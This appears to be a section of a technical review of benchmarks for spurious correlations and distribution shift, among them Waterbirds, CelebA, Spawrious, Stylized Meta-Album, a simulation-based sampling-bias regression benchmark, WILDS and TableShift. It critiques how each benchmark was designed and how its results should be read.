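- Little room for improvement remains. GroupDRO already reaches 90.5% in the worst group when it can use group labels.
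- With two classes, a guess is right half the time, and the test contains no kind of background that is missing from training.
- About 4% of the species labels in CUB are wrong, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a paper on telling similar categories apart. The error rate for Waterbirds should be lower, since confusing two species of gull doesn't change the class.

*AIM* (2025) mentions a harder version in common use, in which the background matches the bird in every training image. With no counterexamples, the labels alone don't determine whether the bird or the background is the feature to learn. A method that succeeds on this version must use other information, such as earlier training on other photographs or an outline of the bird.

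Waterbirds was easy to make because CUB already had pixel-accurate outlines of the birds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which still tests on Waterbirds and Spawrious, gives an idea of the work needed without such outlines. One annotator took slightly more than four hours to mark the bird in 287 images, using coarse patches instead of exact outlines. At that rate, marking all 11,788 images in Waterbirds would take about 165 hours.

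### CelebA

CelebA consists of real, unaltered portraits. In the usual task, the model predicts whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. The totals in *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) imply the following groups.

| | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,749 | 82,685 | 2% |
| Women | 28,234 | 89,931 | 24% |

Overall, 15% of the people are blond. The bias magnitude is 0.17 nats for men and 0.03 for women, so the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is 0.42. This bias is much weaker than that in Waterbirds, and weaker than the link between gender and make-up that made CelebA resemble artificial benchmarks in the study by Kuang and colleagues. A dataset's bias depends on which two attributes the designer pairs.

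Gender alone is no use for predicting blond hair, since most men and most women aren't blond. A model that always answers "not blond" is right 85% of the time and wrong about every blond man. Low accuracy on blond men, who make up 0.9% of the images, may therefore reflect the rarity of blond hair as much as any reliance on gender. That would also explain why balancing the classes helps so much.

The cause is hard to establish because men and women in celebrity portraits also differ in hair length, make-up and probably age and lighting, and a model could be using any of these. The selection mechanism is also unknown, so sampling bias may account for only part of the association.

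### Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues responded to these defects with six requirements for a benchmark of spurious features:

1. The images should look like photographs.
2. There should be more than two classes, so that fewer guesses are right.
3. The classes should resemble each other, and each should vary internally.
4. The backgrounds should be as complex as real ones.
5. The training data should come from several environments.
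6. The benchmark should have several levels of difficulty.

The benchmark's designers generated 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six settings, such as a beach, a jungle and snow. They used a template to produce prompts that varied the fur colour, pose, setting and time of day, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, made the pictures from these prompts. A second model captioned each picture, and the designers kept only those whose captions contained the necessary keywords, such as "dog". This filter removes pictures without a dog, which did occur, but a caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm its breed, so the breed label is only as reliable as the generator's response to the prompt.

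The benchmark has two kinds of correlation. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in most training images and a background common to all breeds in the rest. For example, bulldogs appear in the desert in 97% of their images in one training environment and 87% in the other, and on the beach in the rest. In the test, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to another breed in training. In the many-to-many version, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. In the hard variant, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds in the test.

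Models that scored 98 to 99% on ID tests did far worse here. With ResNet50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, the best of six methods reached 68.9% on the hard many-to-many task, and ERM reached 58.7%. The errors suggest that the models relied on backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one task, ERM most often mistook dachshunds for labradors, and the test dachshunds stood in snow, as most of the training labradors had.

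The measures from the previous section reveal a weakness in this design. Lynch and colleagues expect methods such as IRM to infer from the change from 97% to 87% that the background is spurious. But these percentages are again P(a | y). In both environments every desert image shows a bulldog, and the beach images are divided equally among the four breeds, so P(y | a) doesn't change. Background therefore passes IRM's criterion. It also does so in the many-to-many version, where the pair of backgrounds perfectly identifies the pair of breeds in both training environments. IRM had the lowest average score with the smaller of the two networks tested, which Lynch and colleagues read as support for earlier doubts about the method. This is weak evidence, because the training data contained no change that IRM could detect. Differences between methods on Spawrious may depend more on how well each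 preserves what the network had learned about dogs from ImageNet.

The difficulty levels are also less reliable than their names suggest. Lynch and colleagues set them based on ERM's performance and offer no theoretical reason for the order. With ResNet50, ERM did worse on the medium many-to-many task (53.1%) than on the hard one. Choosing splits by ERM's results may exaggerate its disadvantage against other methods.

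### Stylized Meta-Album

Waterbirds has four groups, Spawrious has 24 combinations of breed and setting, and Stylized Meta-Album, by Mussard and colleagues, has 4,800 groups. Mussard and colleagues took 12 collections of real images, including birds, plant diseases, aerial views and sports, and kept 20 classes from each. They redrew every image in 20 styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting. Their style-transfer program adjusts the features of a photograph to match the average and spread of the same features in a style image, which changes colours and textures but mostly leaves the subject recognisable. For the styles they kept, a classifier's accuracy on the redrawn images was more than 80% of its accuracy on the originals. Some images contain visible artefacts.

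Producing the data takes little computing time. At 0.02 seconds per image, the 2.86 million images would take about 16 hours on a laptop graphics card. An older technique that makes better-looking images takes over a minute for each, so it would need more than five years. Running the benchmark takes much more computing than producing the data. Comparing seven methods took about 5,000 hours of computing on data-centre graphics cards.

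The user sets the bias with two numbers, K and μ. There are K classes and K styles. Each class keeps all its training images in one dominant style and a fraction μ of them in each of the other styles. The test set is balanced, and all versions of a photograph go into the same split, so the test set contains no restyled training photographs.

Mussard and colleagues report that simple balancing, which discards cases until all groups are equally large, competes well with more elaborate methods. It often matched or beat GroupDRO, especially when μ was small. The ranking of methods changed with μ, so a comparison at a single bias strength can mislead. With many groups, the worst group's accuracy was too noisy for choosing training settings, and the average accuracy of the three worst groups worked better.

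Their most striking finding is that ERM caught up as K increased. At K = 12, no method that trained without group labels did significantly better than ERM on any of the eight datasets tested. Mussard and colleagues suggest that diversity itself reduces bias. There is a simpler explanation, though, because with μ fixed a larger K also weakens the association. If the classes are equally common, the share of a class's training images that have its dominant style is

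1 / (1 + (K − 1)μ)

At μ = 0.1, this share is 91% for K = 2 and 48% for K = 12, while the bias magnitude falls from 0.55 to 0.37 nats. Separating the effect of diversity from that of a weaker bias would require lowering μ to about 0.009 at K = 12, which keeps the share at 91%.

### What each kind of data can establish

The advantage of artificial data is that the designer knows why a model fails. When accuracy on Colored MNIST drops to 17%, the only possible reason is the change in the relation between colour and label. The designer can also repeat the experiment with a weaker bias, or without one, and measure the difference. This is rarely possible with natural data. If a model trained on tissue slides from one hospital does badly at another, the cause may be the stain, the scanner, the patients or how pathologists assigned the labels, and these usually change together.

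A failure on artificially biased data may never happen in practice, because the designer decides how strong the bias is, how many cases it affects and how easy the spurious feature is to learn. Natural datasets, such as those in the WILDS collection of real distribution shifts, contain biases that arose when people gathered the data. Poor performance on them is clearly relevant, at least to applications like those the data came from.

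Artificial data are therefore suited to testing whether a model relies on a particular feature, while natural data are suited to estimating how accurate the model will be in a given deployment.

Resampling real data is a useful compromise because only the selection is artificial. For sampling bias it is probably the most faithful one, since the bias itself comes from choosing which cases to keep. Salaudeen and Koyejo resampled PACS, a collection of images of objects in several styles, into three environments with two classes. In the first, one class (dogs, guitars, houses and people) came from cartoons and the other (elephants, giraffes and horses) from paintings. The second reversed the styles, and the third contained photographs of both classes. ERM scored 31.2% on the first environment and 42.8% on the second, each time after training on the other two. Both scores are below the 50% expected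 from guessing, so the model had evidently learned the style.

Resampling requires a label for the spurious feature and enough cases in every group, but rare combinations often have too few cases. Simulations, such as the mechanics data of Yuan and colleagues, avoid this shortage because the designer can generate more cases.

| What the designer wants to know | Data to use | What to check first |
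|---|---|---|
| Can a method detect and ignore a spurious feature at all? | An added feature, as in Colored MNIST | P(y \| a) differs between training environments, and the pooled association is stronger than the reliable feature |
| How do results change with the strength of the bias or the number of groups? | Composites or style transfer with adjustable proportions | Changing one quantity leaves the others fixed |
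| Does the failure also occur in realistic scenes that nobody has photographed? | Generated images | A person has compared a sample of images with their prompts |
| Would a known selection rule harm a model on real inputs? | Real data, resampled by that rule | The spurious feature has labels, and every group has enough test cases |
| How accurate will a model be in one particular deployment? | Real data collected there | The test cases represent the people or objects the model will serve |
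| Why does a model fail in use? | Real data to find the failure, then copies with one feature edited | Editing that feature alone changes the predictions |

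## Drawing a biased sample from simulation data

Yuan and colleagues built their sampling-bias benchmark for mechanics from computer simulations. They added no artificial feature and introduced bias only by choosing which simulated cases to keep. The task is regression, meaning the model predicts a number, whereas the digit, bird and dog benchmarks in the previous section are all classification tasks.

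### The task and the selection rule

The cases come from a public collection. Lejeune (2019), in *Mechanical MNIST*, turned 70,000 images of handwritten digits into simulated blocks of material, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, and the brightness b of a pixel, from 0 to 255, sets the stiffness E of one small part of the block:

E = 1 + (s − 1) · b/255

With s = 100, the background has a stiffness of 1 and the brightest parts of the digit a stiffness of 100. A finite-element program, which divides the block into small elements and solves for their deformation, then stretches the block by half its width in both directions. The model receives the 784 stiffness values and must predict the change in strain energy, the energy the material stores as it deforms. This change averages 567.5 over the training simulations, with a standard deviation of 47.4.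 The simulations are dimensionless.

The hidden feature V is the sum of the 784 stiffness values. Yuan and colleagues standardised both V and the energy y, subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its standard deviation, and gave each case a selection probability proportional to

P = |r|^(−5|y − sign(r)V|)

For positive r, the rule favours cases whose energy and total stiffness are equally far above, or equally far below, their averages. For negative r, it favours cases where one is as far above its average as the other is below. At r = 15, a case's chance of selection roughly halves with each extra 0.05 of mismatch, which is the quantity between the bars in the exponent. At r = 1, all cases have the same chance.

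| r | Use | Cases | Relative weight at a mismatch of 0.1 | Relative weight at a mismatch of 0.5 | Estimated correlation of V and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Training | 9,800 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| −2 | Training | 200 | 0.71 | 0.18 | −0.7 |
| −5 | Test | 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.02 | −0.93 |
| −10 | Test | 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.003 | −0.96 |
| 1 | Test | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Yuan and colleagues held back a fifth of the training cases for validation. The correlations in the last column are estimates from the spreads they published. If V and y are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the standardised energy has a variance of about (1 + ρ)/2 among cases with y ≈ V and (1 − ρ)/2 among cases with y ≈ −V. The energy has a standard deviation of 42.6 in the training data and 22.3 in the r = −10 test, against 47.4 overall. Dividing by 47.4 and squaring gives variances of 0.81 and 0.22, which imply correlations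 of 0.62 and 0.56.

The estimates show that r is a poor scale for the strength of the bias. The tests at −5 and −10 are nearly identical, so they can't show how errors grow as the bias gets stronger. Values such as −1.2, −1.5 and −2 would have been more informative. Designers who use this rule should report both r and the correlation in each finished set.

The rule can also require more well-matched cases than the collection contains. By the same estimate, only about 5,300 of the 60,000 training simulations have a mismatch below 0.1 at r = 15, but roughly 7,300 of the 9,800 draws should fall there. The paper does not state whether a case can be drawn more than once. If it cannot, the true bias is weaker than the formula implies. With repeated draws, more than half of the validation cases would also be in the training data, and the validation error would be too low. A designer can avoid this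 overlap by dividing the simulations into training, validation and test pools before drawing from any of them.

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether comparing the inputs would reveal the bias. They compared the sets on the first principal component, the weighted combination of stiffness values along which the maps vary most. The r = 15 training set had a mean of −1 and the representative test set a mean of 65, with standard deviations of 217 and 211, so the two distributions mostly overlap. As in the 1,000-case example, the bias is in the relationship between two quantities, which is easy to miss in a summary of the inputs alone.

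### Where the rule came from

The rule comes from Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (a different group from the Kuang and colleagues who defined bias magnitude). They applied it only to synthetic data, though the paper also has an experiment with air-quality records from ten US states. In the main synthetic experiment, each case has ten features. The outcome is a weighted sum of five of them, plus the product of three of those five, plus noise. The other five have no effect on the outcome, but the selection rule ties one of them to it, with r between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1.

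Kuang, Xiong and colleagues then fitted a linear regression, which has no term for the product. Because selection has made the useless feature correlated with the outcome, the feature partly makes up for the missing term, and the regression gives it a nonzero weight when the correct weight is zero. Their own method first reweights the training cases to remove the correlations between features. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the error across test sets with many values of r.

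| r in training | Linear regression: average error | Linear regression: spread | Reweighted regression: average error | Reweighted regression: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.486 | 0.058 | 0.476 | 0.010 |
| 1.7 | 0.514 | 0.090 | 0.473 | 0.012 |
| 2.0 | 0.568 | 0.144 | 0.476 | 0.008 |

Ordinary regression does steadily worse as selection gets stronger, which is good evidence that selection causes the damage. But with r = 1.7 in training, reweighting did worse than ordinary regression on test sets with r above 1.3, where the useless feature still helped prediction.

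The rule compares the useless feature with the noise-free part of the outcome, so selection depends only on the inputs and P(y | x) stays the same. This matters for the mechanics benchmark because, given enough data, a regression that included the product term would learn to ignore the useless feature. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (2018) used an earlier design that lacked this property. Its selection could leave the useless features correlated with the outcome even among cases with the same values for all the useful ones, which broke the paper's own assumption about the data.

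Yuan and colleagues select on y itself, which leaves P(y | x) unchanged only because simulated energies contain no noise. Selecting laboratory measurements with the same formula would mean selecting partly on measurement error, which would bring back the 2018 problem.

### In what sense the total stiffness is spurious

In the 2020 design the spurious feature is a separate input with no effect on the outcome. V is instead a sum of inputs that all contribute to the energy, and its correlation with the energy is about 0.6 even without biased selection.

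In another experiment in the same paper, Yuan and colleagues varied s, the stiffness of the digit. Lowering s from 100 to 50 cuts the average V from 10,925 to about 5,800, but the average energy was 562 in their s = 50 sample, close to the 567.5 at s = 100. The digit is so much stiffer than its surroundings that it barely deforms at either setting, and nearly all the stretching happens in the soft background. The energy therefore depends mainly on the digit's size and position, and at a fixed s, V is a proxy for size.

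The correlation with V is therefore real, but selection raises it from about 0.6 to 0.99, so a model can fit the training data well using V while learning little about shape. The correlation is weaker in the representative test set but still present. In the reversed sets it has the opposite sign, which would not happen in use unless someone selected materials in a very odd way. The representative set measures accuracy in a plausible deployment, while the reversed sets help detect reliance on V.

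Changing s would be a more direct test of reliance, because the same digit at s = 50 has about half the V and almost the same energy. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test, training networks on unselected digits at s = 100 and s = 90 and testing them at lower values. At s = 75, networks with ordinary training predicted energies that were too low, as one would expect if they associate lower total stiffness with lower energy. This suggests that networks rely on V even when trained on unselected digits, although the errors could also have arisen because stiffness values of 75 were new to those networks.

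An interpretable model could reveal such reliance. Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, propose replacing a trained network with a model built from weighted sums over the input. V is the simplest such sum, with the same weight everywhere. If such a model were fitted to a network trained at r = 15 and its weights were almost uniform, the designer would know that the network had learned something close to V.

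### Results for four training methods

Yuan and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that add a penalty computed from the two training environments:

- IRM penalises a network if multiplying its predictions by a constant would lower the error in one of the environments.
- REx, or risk extrapolation, penalises differences between the errors in the environments.
- IGA, or inter-gradient alignment, penalises differences between the gradients, which are the changes to the network's weights that would lower the error fastest in each environment.

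They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit receives all the values from the previous layer, and LeNet, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters across the whole map. For each combination, they trained 15 networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They chose the strength of the penalties using validation cases from the training environments only. The table gives root mean squared errors. Its first row gives the standard deviation of the energies in each set, which equals the error of always predicting that set's mean.

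| | Validation | Test, r = −5 | Test, r = −10 | Test, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the energy | 41.23 | 22.45 | 22.27 | 47.57 |
| MLP, ERM | 11.96 | 29.54 | 26.63 | 29.21 |
| MLP, IRM | 11.05 | 29.00 | 25.51 | 28.08 |
| MLP, REx | 7.77 | 25.85 | 21.29 | 22.99 |
| MLP, IGA | 7.15 | 16.25 | 15.91 | 18.24 |
| LeNet, ERM | 5.41 | 10.97 | 10.89 | 13.22 |
| LeNet, IRM | 5.74 | 10.96 | 10.92 | 13.02 |
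| LeNet, REx | 5.30 | 11.17 | 11.06 | 13.53 |
| LeNet, IGA | 6.21 | 10.28 | 10.08 | 11.74 |

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing the MLP with LeNet cut ERM's error on the representative set from 29.21 to 13.22, whereas the best method reduced the MLP's error only to 18.24. One possible reason is that a single unit of the MLP can add up the whole map, which makes V very easy to learn. LeNet first passes the map through small filters and keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, so it has no such shortcut.

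IGA was the only method that beat ERM on every test set with both networks, but with LeNet its advantage was small, and part of it came from averaging the 15 predictions. A single LeNet trained with IGA had an average error of 11.16 at r = −5, against 11.42 for ERM. IGA's validation error with LeNet was higher than ERM's, so anyone choosing between the two by validation error would have picked ERM, which did worse on every test set.

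Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with handwritten letters. IGA again helped the MLP, lowering its error on the representative set from 42.42 to 33.28. With LeNet, the four methods' errors were within about one unit of each other on every test set.

Two features of the set-up may have limited how much the penalties could help. First, only the r = −2 environment provides evidence that the relation between V and y can change, and it contributes just 160 training cases. The networks may have memorised these cases, which would leave hardly any difference between environments to penalise. Second, the ERM objective, as Yuan and colleagues write it, adds the average error in one environment to the average error in the other. If their program does the same, each of the 160 cases counts 49 times as much as each of the 7,840 others. This weighting would already be a correction for the bias,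 making ERM a stronger baseline than simple pooling.

Yuan and colleagues call sampling bias the most challenging of the three problems they studied, because the special methods helped least with it. For LeNet, however, it produced the smallest errors. With ERM, LeNet's test errors on digits were 22, 36, 43 and 31 when s fell to 75, 50, 25 and 10 respectively, compared with 11 to 13 under sampling bias. The special methods may have helped little partly because there was less error to remove.

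### Is the error due to the bias or to poor coverage?

LeNet's error was higher on the representative set than on the reversed ones. If reliance on V were the main problem, one might expect the reversed sets to be the hardest. An alternative explanation is that selection at r = 15 leaves out most kinds of digit, and a network can be inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs without relying on any particular feature.

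However, we can't settle this from the raw errors alone. A model that relied completely on V would predict y = V in standardised units. On a reversed set, its prediction would be as far from the mean as the right answer but on the opposite side, so its error would be about twice the standard deviation of the energy, or 45. On the representative set, where the correlation is 0.6, its error would be 47.4 × √(2 × 0.4), or about 42. Its error would therefore be nearly the same on all three test sets, and its validation error would be only about 8, lower than the MLP's under ERM.

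When the errors are measured relative to the spread of the energies, their order reverses. LeNet's error under ERM is 28% of the standard deviation on the representative set and 49% on both reversed sets. The MLP's is 61% on the representative set and 132% and 120% on the reversed sets, where it did worse than always predicting the mean. These results are consistent with both models relying on V to some extent, the MLP much more than LeNet. But the reversed sets also consist of the cases that r = 15 makes rarest in training, so we would expect the same order from poor coverage of those cases.

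Yuan and colleagues did not include a control trained on an unbiased set of the same size, with 10,000 cases drawn at r = 1, divided in the same way and tested on the same three sets. The control's errors would show how well each network can do with that much data, and any additional error after training on the biased sample would be due to selection. Their experiments with different values of s provide a rough substitute, because the networks were trained on 4,000 unselected cases and validated on unselected cases too.

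| ERM's error on unselected cases | After training on 4,000 unselected cases | After training on 8,000 selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, MLP | 20.85 | 29.21 |
| Digits, LeNet | 10.04 | 13.22 |
| Letters, MLP | 36.21 | 42.42 |
| Letters, LeNet | 28.47 | 28.27 |

The comparison is imperfect, because the unselected cases mix s = 100 with s = 90 and the two experiments scaled their inputs differently. But 8,000 selected cases seem to be no more useful for training than 4,000 random ones, and less useful in three of the four rows. The selection does harm, but much less than the rise in LeNet's error on digits from 5.41 in validation to 13.22 in the test suggests. The validation cases were unusually easy, because V nearly determined their energy. A designer who measures a bias's harm as the gap between validation and test error will overstate it in the same way.

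The equal-size control would measure the total loss of accuracy from selection, but not how much of that loss comes from reliance on V. Reliance on V is hard to separate from poor coverage in noise-free data, where the association exists only because certain cases are missing. The signs of the errors would help distinguish them. A network that relies on V should predict too much energy for maps whose total stiffness is high for their energy, and too little for maps where it is low. Poor coverage alone should give errors in both directions. Yuan and colleagues published scatter plots of predicted against true energies, but a plot of the errors against y − V would show this pattern more clearly.

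Other synthetic studies include controls of this kind. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020) compares its method with one that discards training cases until the unwanted association is gone. Discarding cases also shrinks the training set, so a designer who copies this comparison should cut the biased set to the same size. Ulichney and Coston vary one factor at a time. In one series of experiments they move the average of the inputs further from that of the training data, and in another they hold the inputs fixed and strengthen the selection. In the mechanics benchmark, the equivalent would be a series of equal-sized training sets with r rising from 1 to 15.

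### Later use and newer regression benchmarks

The biased split seems to have had little use outside the group that made it. Yuan's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Machine learning powered insights into metamaterial prediction and design*, presents the benchmark again with the same conclusions and lists shuffled data, in which nobody knows which environment a case came from, as a problem for future work. The parent collection is still in use. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, use its simulations of blocks stretched in one direction to search for compact equations, but they don't use the biased sample.

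Newer regression benchmarks in engineering mostly test whether models can handle conditions outside the range of their training data. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSHIFT*, provide four industrial simulation tasks: hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. Models train on some configurations and predict others, such as parts with new dimensions. *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (2026) uses SIMSHIFT to evaluate a method that adjusts a model during testing. *In-context learning as a retraining-free paradigm for constitutive modeling* (2026) uses four test sets of increasing diversity, which helps to locate where a model fails. The simplest contains 400 new materials in familiar shapes under familiar loads, and later sets add new shapes and new ways of loading them.

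Two studies of concrete examine coverage directly. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) tracks OOD performance as the training set grows, and shows that adding cases from the test domain improves it. *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026) compares networks trained on narrower data with one trained on all four of the study's microstructure types. It also computes the maximum mean discrepancy on a network's internal features to judge, without running the computationally intensive simulation, whether a new microstructure resembles the training data. That check may miss a bias like the one at r = 15, since Ye and colleagues found that the same distance, used as a general-purpose measure, barely changed under correlation shift.

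None of these newer designs creates a misleading association by selecting among ordinary cases. A designer who needs a regression test that does this can still start from Yuan and colleagues' rule and add a range of milder values of r and the unbiased control.

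## Splitting real data by hospital, place, time or population

Many real datasets record where each case came from. If every X-ray is labelled with its hospital, a designer can train models on data from some hospitals and test them on data from others, without adding a feature or discarding cases by a formula. The resulting shift is one that really occurred, but the designer has little control over it, and much of the work is interpreting the scores.

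In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets of this kind that each met three criteria. Ordinary models had to do much worse on the OOD test than on ID data. The split and the metric had to reflect a real use, so Koh and colleagues chose them with specialists in each field. The training data had to give models some chance of coping with the shift, so it includes several environments and a label for each.

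Because of the first criterion, the collection can't show how often shifts hurt performance. Koh and colleagues left out a driving dataset in which changes of user, weather, time and location caused no substantial drop in performance at recognising which objects were present. They also left out several splits of Amazon and Yelp reviews on which performance dropped only modestly.

### New environments and changed proportions

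A source label can support two tests. In domain generalisation, the test environments are absent from training, as when a model is tested on data from a new hospital. The usual score is the average over the test cases. In subpopulation shift, every kind of case appears in training but some are rare, and the usual score is worst-group accuracy.

The WILDS dataset of online comments is of the second type. The model must recognise toxic comments, and the groups depend on which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions. ERM classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but only 56.0% in the worst group. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. It generally did no better than ERM on the datasets with new environments, which is unsurprising because it can only give more weight to a rare group if the training data include examples of that group.

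Some applications involve both problems. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, the model classifies the type of building or land use and is tested on more recent images than it was trained on. Its score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst. The differences between regions appeared only when the test images were later than the training images, so comparing regions alone would have missed them.

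### Making the split

The first decision is where to split the training data from the test data. The split should follow a boundary that the model will cross in use. Medical data can naturally be split by hospital, since developers get data from a few hospitals and hope to sell to many. Koh and colleagues describe an unrealistic split, in which a pedestrian detector is trained only on daytime photographs and tested only on night-time ones. The photographs would be real, but any sensible developer would have included some night-time ones in the training data.

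Related records must stay on the same side of the split. A camera triggered by an animal takes several photographs in quick succession, and a model trained on one of them can recognise the next by its details. Koh and colleagues therefore put each burst in a single set. Slides from one patient must also stay together, even if the patient was treated at two of the hospitals.

The designer also needs an OOD validation set, drawn from environments that appear in neither the training data nor the test set. Without one, developers have to choose models by ID scores or by repeatedly checking the test set. On the hospital dataset described below, choosing settings by ID validation gave 98.7% on ID data and 65.8% on the test hospital, while choosing them by OOD validation gave 93.2% and 70.3%. The gap between the two scores shrank from 33 points to 23, but more than half of that change came from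 the lower ID score.

Last, the designer holds back an ID comparison set from the training environments. This set should not contain near-copies of the training cases, so for the camera photographs Koh and colleagues used images taken on different days from the training images.

### Camelyon17 and iWildCam

Splits like these can give very different results, as two of the WILDS datasets show. In Camelyon17, the model must decide whether a small patch cut from a microscope image of a lymph node contains tumour tissue. In iWildCam, it sorts camera-trap photographs into 182 classes, one of them for empty frames. The scores are for models trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

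| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 5 hospitals | 323 cameras |
| Training | 3 hospitals | 243 cameras, 129,809 images |
| OOD validation | 1 hospital | 32 cameras, 14,961 images |
| OOD test | 1 hospital | 48 cameras, 42,791 images |
| ID test | New patches from the training hospitals | 8,154 images from the training cameras |
| Metric | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
| ID score | 93.2 | 47.0 |
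| OOD score | 70.3 | 31.0 |

Macro F1 scores each species by combining the share of its animals that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right, then averages the scores over species. A rare species therefore counts as much as a common one, which suits conservation work. The problem looks less serious when measured by accuracy, which fell only from 75.7% to 71.6% on the same test images.

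Accuracy also differed between the two sets of new cameras. It was 62.7% on the validation cameras, nine points lower than on the test cameras, but macro F1 was six points higher on the validation cameras. Their accuracy was lower partly because they took fewer empty frames. Macro F1 also depends on a set's contents, since it averages over the species present, and these differ between sets. A designer should publish the class frequencies of every set next to the scores.

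In Camelyon17, half of the patches in each set show tumour tissue. This balance removes label shift, which makes the effect of changed images easier to see. But real slides contain far more normal tissue than tumour, so 70.3% is not the accuracy a pathologist would see in practice.

Koh and colleagues used networks that were standard in 2020, so the table shows how large the drop was for that generation, not the best current scores. They set up a public leaderboard for later methods. In their comparison, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL (which penalises differences between environments in the averages and covariances of a network's features) all did worse than ERM on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, CORAL beat ERM by less than two points, while IRM and GroupDRO scored at least seven points below ERM.

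### Separating the shift from a harder test

A drop in performance from ID to OOD data doesn't prove that the change of environment caused it, since the new environment may be harder. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of overhead photographs in which the model must find each head of wheat. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are hard to tell apart even for a model trained on those regions.

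The remedy is to keep the test cases fixed and change only the training data. Two of the five ways Koh and colleagues describe to obtain the in-distribution (ID) score do this.

| Train on | Test on | Same test cases as the OOD score? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments only | Test environments | Yes | Needs as much labelled data there as in the training set |
| A mixture of both | Test environments | Yes | The model has to fit both at once, so the ID score may be too low |
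| Training environments | Training environments | No | Mixes the shift with differences in difficulty |
| All groups | All groups, reporting the average | No | Same, and a rare group may be harder for other reasons |
| A random part of all the data | Another random part | No | Same |

None of the ten datasets had enough data for the first design, so Koh and colleagues used the second where they could. They replaced some training cases with cases from the test environments, keeping the training set about the same size. For wheat, accuracy on the test regions was 63.3% when the training set included cases from those regions and 49.6% when it didn't. The difficulty of the test regions therefore doesn't fully explain the drop of nearly 14 points.

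The two designs gave different results on the satellite images. ERM reached 57.4% in the worst region on new images from the training years and 32.3% on images from the later years, a drop of 25 points. A model trained on a mixture of early and late images reached 48.6% on the late ones, so the shift accounts for 16 points of the drop. Up to a third of the drop would thus have come from a harder test set. In a dataset for predicting household wealth from satellite images, however, the two designs gave nearly the same ID score (correlations of 0.62 and 0.60, against 0.45 for new countries).

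The published ID scores for Camelyon17 and iWildCam come from the training environments. In iWildCam, hundreds of cameras were randomly assigned to the sets, so training and test cameras should be about equally difficult on average. Camelyon17's test set is a single hospital, which could be harder or easier than the training hospitals even if it was chosen at random, so the 23-point drop should be interpreted more cautiously.

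Sometimes the fixed-test comparison shows no effect of distribution shift. Koh and colleagues tried to predict whether pedestrians whom the New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training a model specifically on the groups with the worst results, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, did not help. These groups already made up more than 90% of the stops. Their accuracy was more likely lower because biased policing made their records noisier, a problem that no method for handling distribution shift would fix.

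Training on the mixture can also reveal a test that no model could pass. Koh and colleagues could not train a model that did well on all cell types at once in a genomics dataset, even with every type in the training data. They left the dataset out, partly because its inputs might not contain enough information to predict the target in every cell type.

### Tables of records

Hospitals, banks and governments keep most of their data in tables, with one row per person and one column per variable. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) builds 15 tasks from public records in this form. Each task has a yes-or-no target, at least 1,000 cases and a statistically significant drop in accuracy for well-tuned standard models. The drops below are in percentage points, for the best gradient-boosted trees (models that add up many small decision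 trees).

| Boundary | Tasks and drops |
|---|---|
| School or type of college | Next answer correct 34.5; low completion rate 11.2 |
| Region of the United States | Voting 2.6; food stamps 2.4; income 1.3 |
| Insurance or route into hospital | Death in intensive care 6.3; readmission 5.9; length of intensive care 3.4 |
| Characteristic of the person | Health insurance, by disability 14.5; lead in blood, by poverty 5.1; diabetes, by race 4.5; hypertension, by body mass 4.4; unemployment, by education 1.3 |
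| Outside estimate of credit risk | Loan repayment 22.6 |
| Length of hospital stay | Sepsis 6.1 |

Models trained in one region performed almost as well in another. The measured drop on the voting task is only 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real drop.

Accuracy dropped most in the four tasks where the frequency of the target changed most. Across models and tasks, the size of the drop had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in target frequency. ID accuracy and the change in target frequency together accounted for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. The choice of boundary can cause such a change. The loan task, for example, splits borrowers by an outside estimate of their risk. Because that estimate is meant to predict repayment, the two groups are bound to repay at different rates.

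Accuracy is a poor measure when target frequencies differ between training and test data. If 90% of training cases and 60% of test cases have the same target, a model that always predicts that target drops from 90% to 60% accuracy, though it has learned nothing that could fail to generalise. A designer should report the accuracy of this constant prediction as a baseline, or also compare the models at equal target frequencies.

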